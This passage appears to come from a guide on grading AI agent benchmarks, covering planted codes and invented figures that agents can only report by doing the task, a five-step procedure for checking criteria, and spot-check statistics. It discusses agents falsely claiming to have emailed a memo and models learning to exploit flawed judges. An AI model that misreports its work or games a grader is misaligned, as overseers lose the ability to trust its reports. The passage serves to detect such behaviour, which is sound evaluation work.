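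An application could still pass by copying the search term into a made-up result. To prevent this, the builder could add a random code to the topic, search for "SearchXyz42", and require the result to include the code, which the application could not display without retrieving the topic. The builder could also search for a word that appears in no topic and require an empty result. This would catch an application that always displays the newest topic.

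The same idea works for the memo. The builder could put an invented regional growth rate, such as 6.37%, in the company's database and require the memo to report it. An agent that never queried the database would be very unlikely to guess the figure. The criterion can state the figure, so even a text-only judge can grade it.

For the email, a test mailbox could reply to each message with a new random code, which the agent must include in its closing note. A program would give the judge the correct code after the run. The mailbox should reply only if the memo is attached, so that a correct code shows finance received the memo and not just a message.

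Planted values work only if the agent cannot find them elsewhere, such as in the test files or a published copy of the benchmark, so the builder should generate new ones for each run. They also change the task slightly, because an agent that knows it must return a code has a stronger reason to send the email than one that expects no check.

### A decision procedure

The procedure below combines the builders' experience with the experimental results. Some parts of it rest on evidence and others on judgement.

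1. Decide how important the criterion is. Its weight is only a starting point: an unsent memo is useless to finance, although the email is worth just 2 points. If the criterion is minor and expensive to check, drop it and say so. Importance is a matter of judgement, but PaperBench provides evidence that dropping criteria can change a score a great deal.

2. Estimate how many of the agents' claims are false. Multiply that rate by the criterion's share of the total score to see how much assumed compliance would inflate the average. There is good evidence against borrowing a rate from another setting, because the same model's rate can differ greatly between tests. How much inflation to accept is a judgement, but it should be well below the difference between models that the benchmark is meant to detect.

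3. Choose the simplest evidence that settles the criterion. Use a written answer if the author can supply one, a program if the fact is always in the same place, and a tool if the judge has to look for it. Experiments show that correct references can help judges greatly. The order of preference is a judgement based on cost and on the many ways in which judges misuse tools.

4. Test the check before relying on it. For the email, try one run in which finance received the memo, one in which it received nothing, and one in which the attachment was missing. The evidence for this step is strong, because wrong references and badly aimed checking programs have both led to wrong verdicts. The number of test cases is a judgement.

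5. If the scores will train a model, do not reward claims that nobody checks. Check every run, check a random sample and penalise false claims, or remove the criterion from the reward. Experiments with written responses show that models learn to exploit a flawed judge. Applying this to actions such as sending email rests mainly on theory.

For the memo, the procedure has the developer write down the answer for the growth figure, rerun the script and query the mailbox automatically for the email. If the developer can't automate the mailbox query, the email criterion should not be used in a training reward unless people check a random sample. In a benchmark, the developer can keep the criterion and use spot checks to correct the average score.

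### A worked example of spot checks

Suppose a benchmark includes several thousand runs in which agents claim to have emailed the memo. Finance can look up individual messages, but each search takes a few minutes. The developer picks 100 claims at random, asks finance to look for the messages, and finds that 30 claims are false. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.09$$

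Here $p$ is the share of false claims in the sample and $n$ is the number of claims checked. The true share is therefore probably between 21% and 39%.

The email accounts for 0.2 of the score. If the judge passes every claim, the average score is about 0.06 too high, with a likely range of 0.04 to 0.08. The developer can subtract 0.06 from the average, but cannot correct the score of a run that nobody checked.

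This sample is large enough to show that the problem is serious, but too small to detect small differences between agents. If 100 claims from one agent include 30 false ones and 100 from another include 20, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so the 10-point gap could be chance. Halving the margin for one agent takes four times as many checks, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 900 checks.

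The formula also assumes that the checks are accurate. If finance's search misses 5% of the messages that did arrive, a true rate of 26% would look like 30%, and a larger sample would not remove this error. The developer can measure how often the search misses messages by sending some test messages and asking finance to find them.

The margin of error follows from standard statistics, but choosing to check 100 claims is a judgement about how much effort to spend. A benchmark with fixed agents may need only one sample per agent. During training, the developer has to take new samples at intervals because the share of false claims may change.
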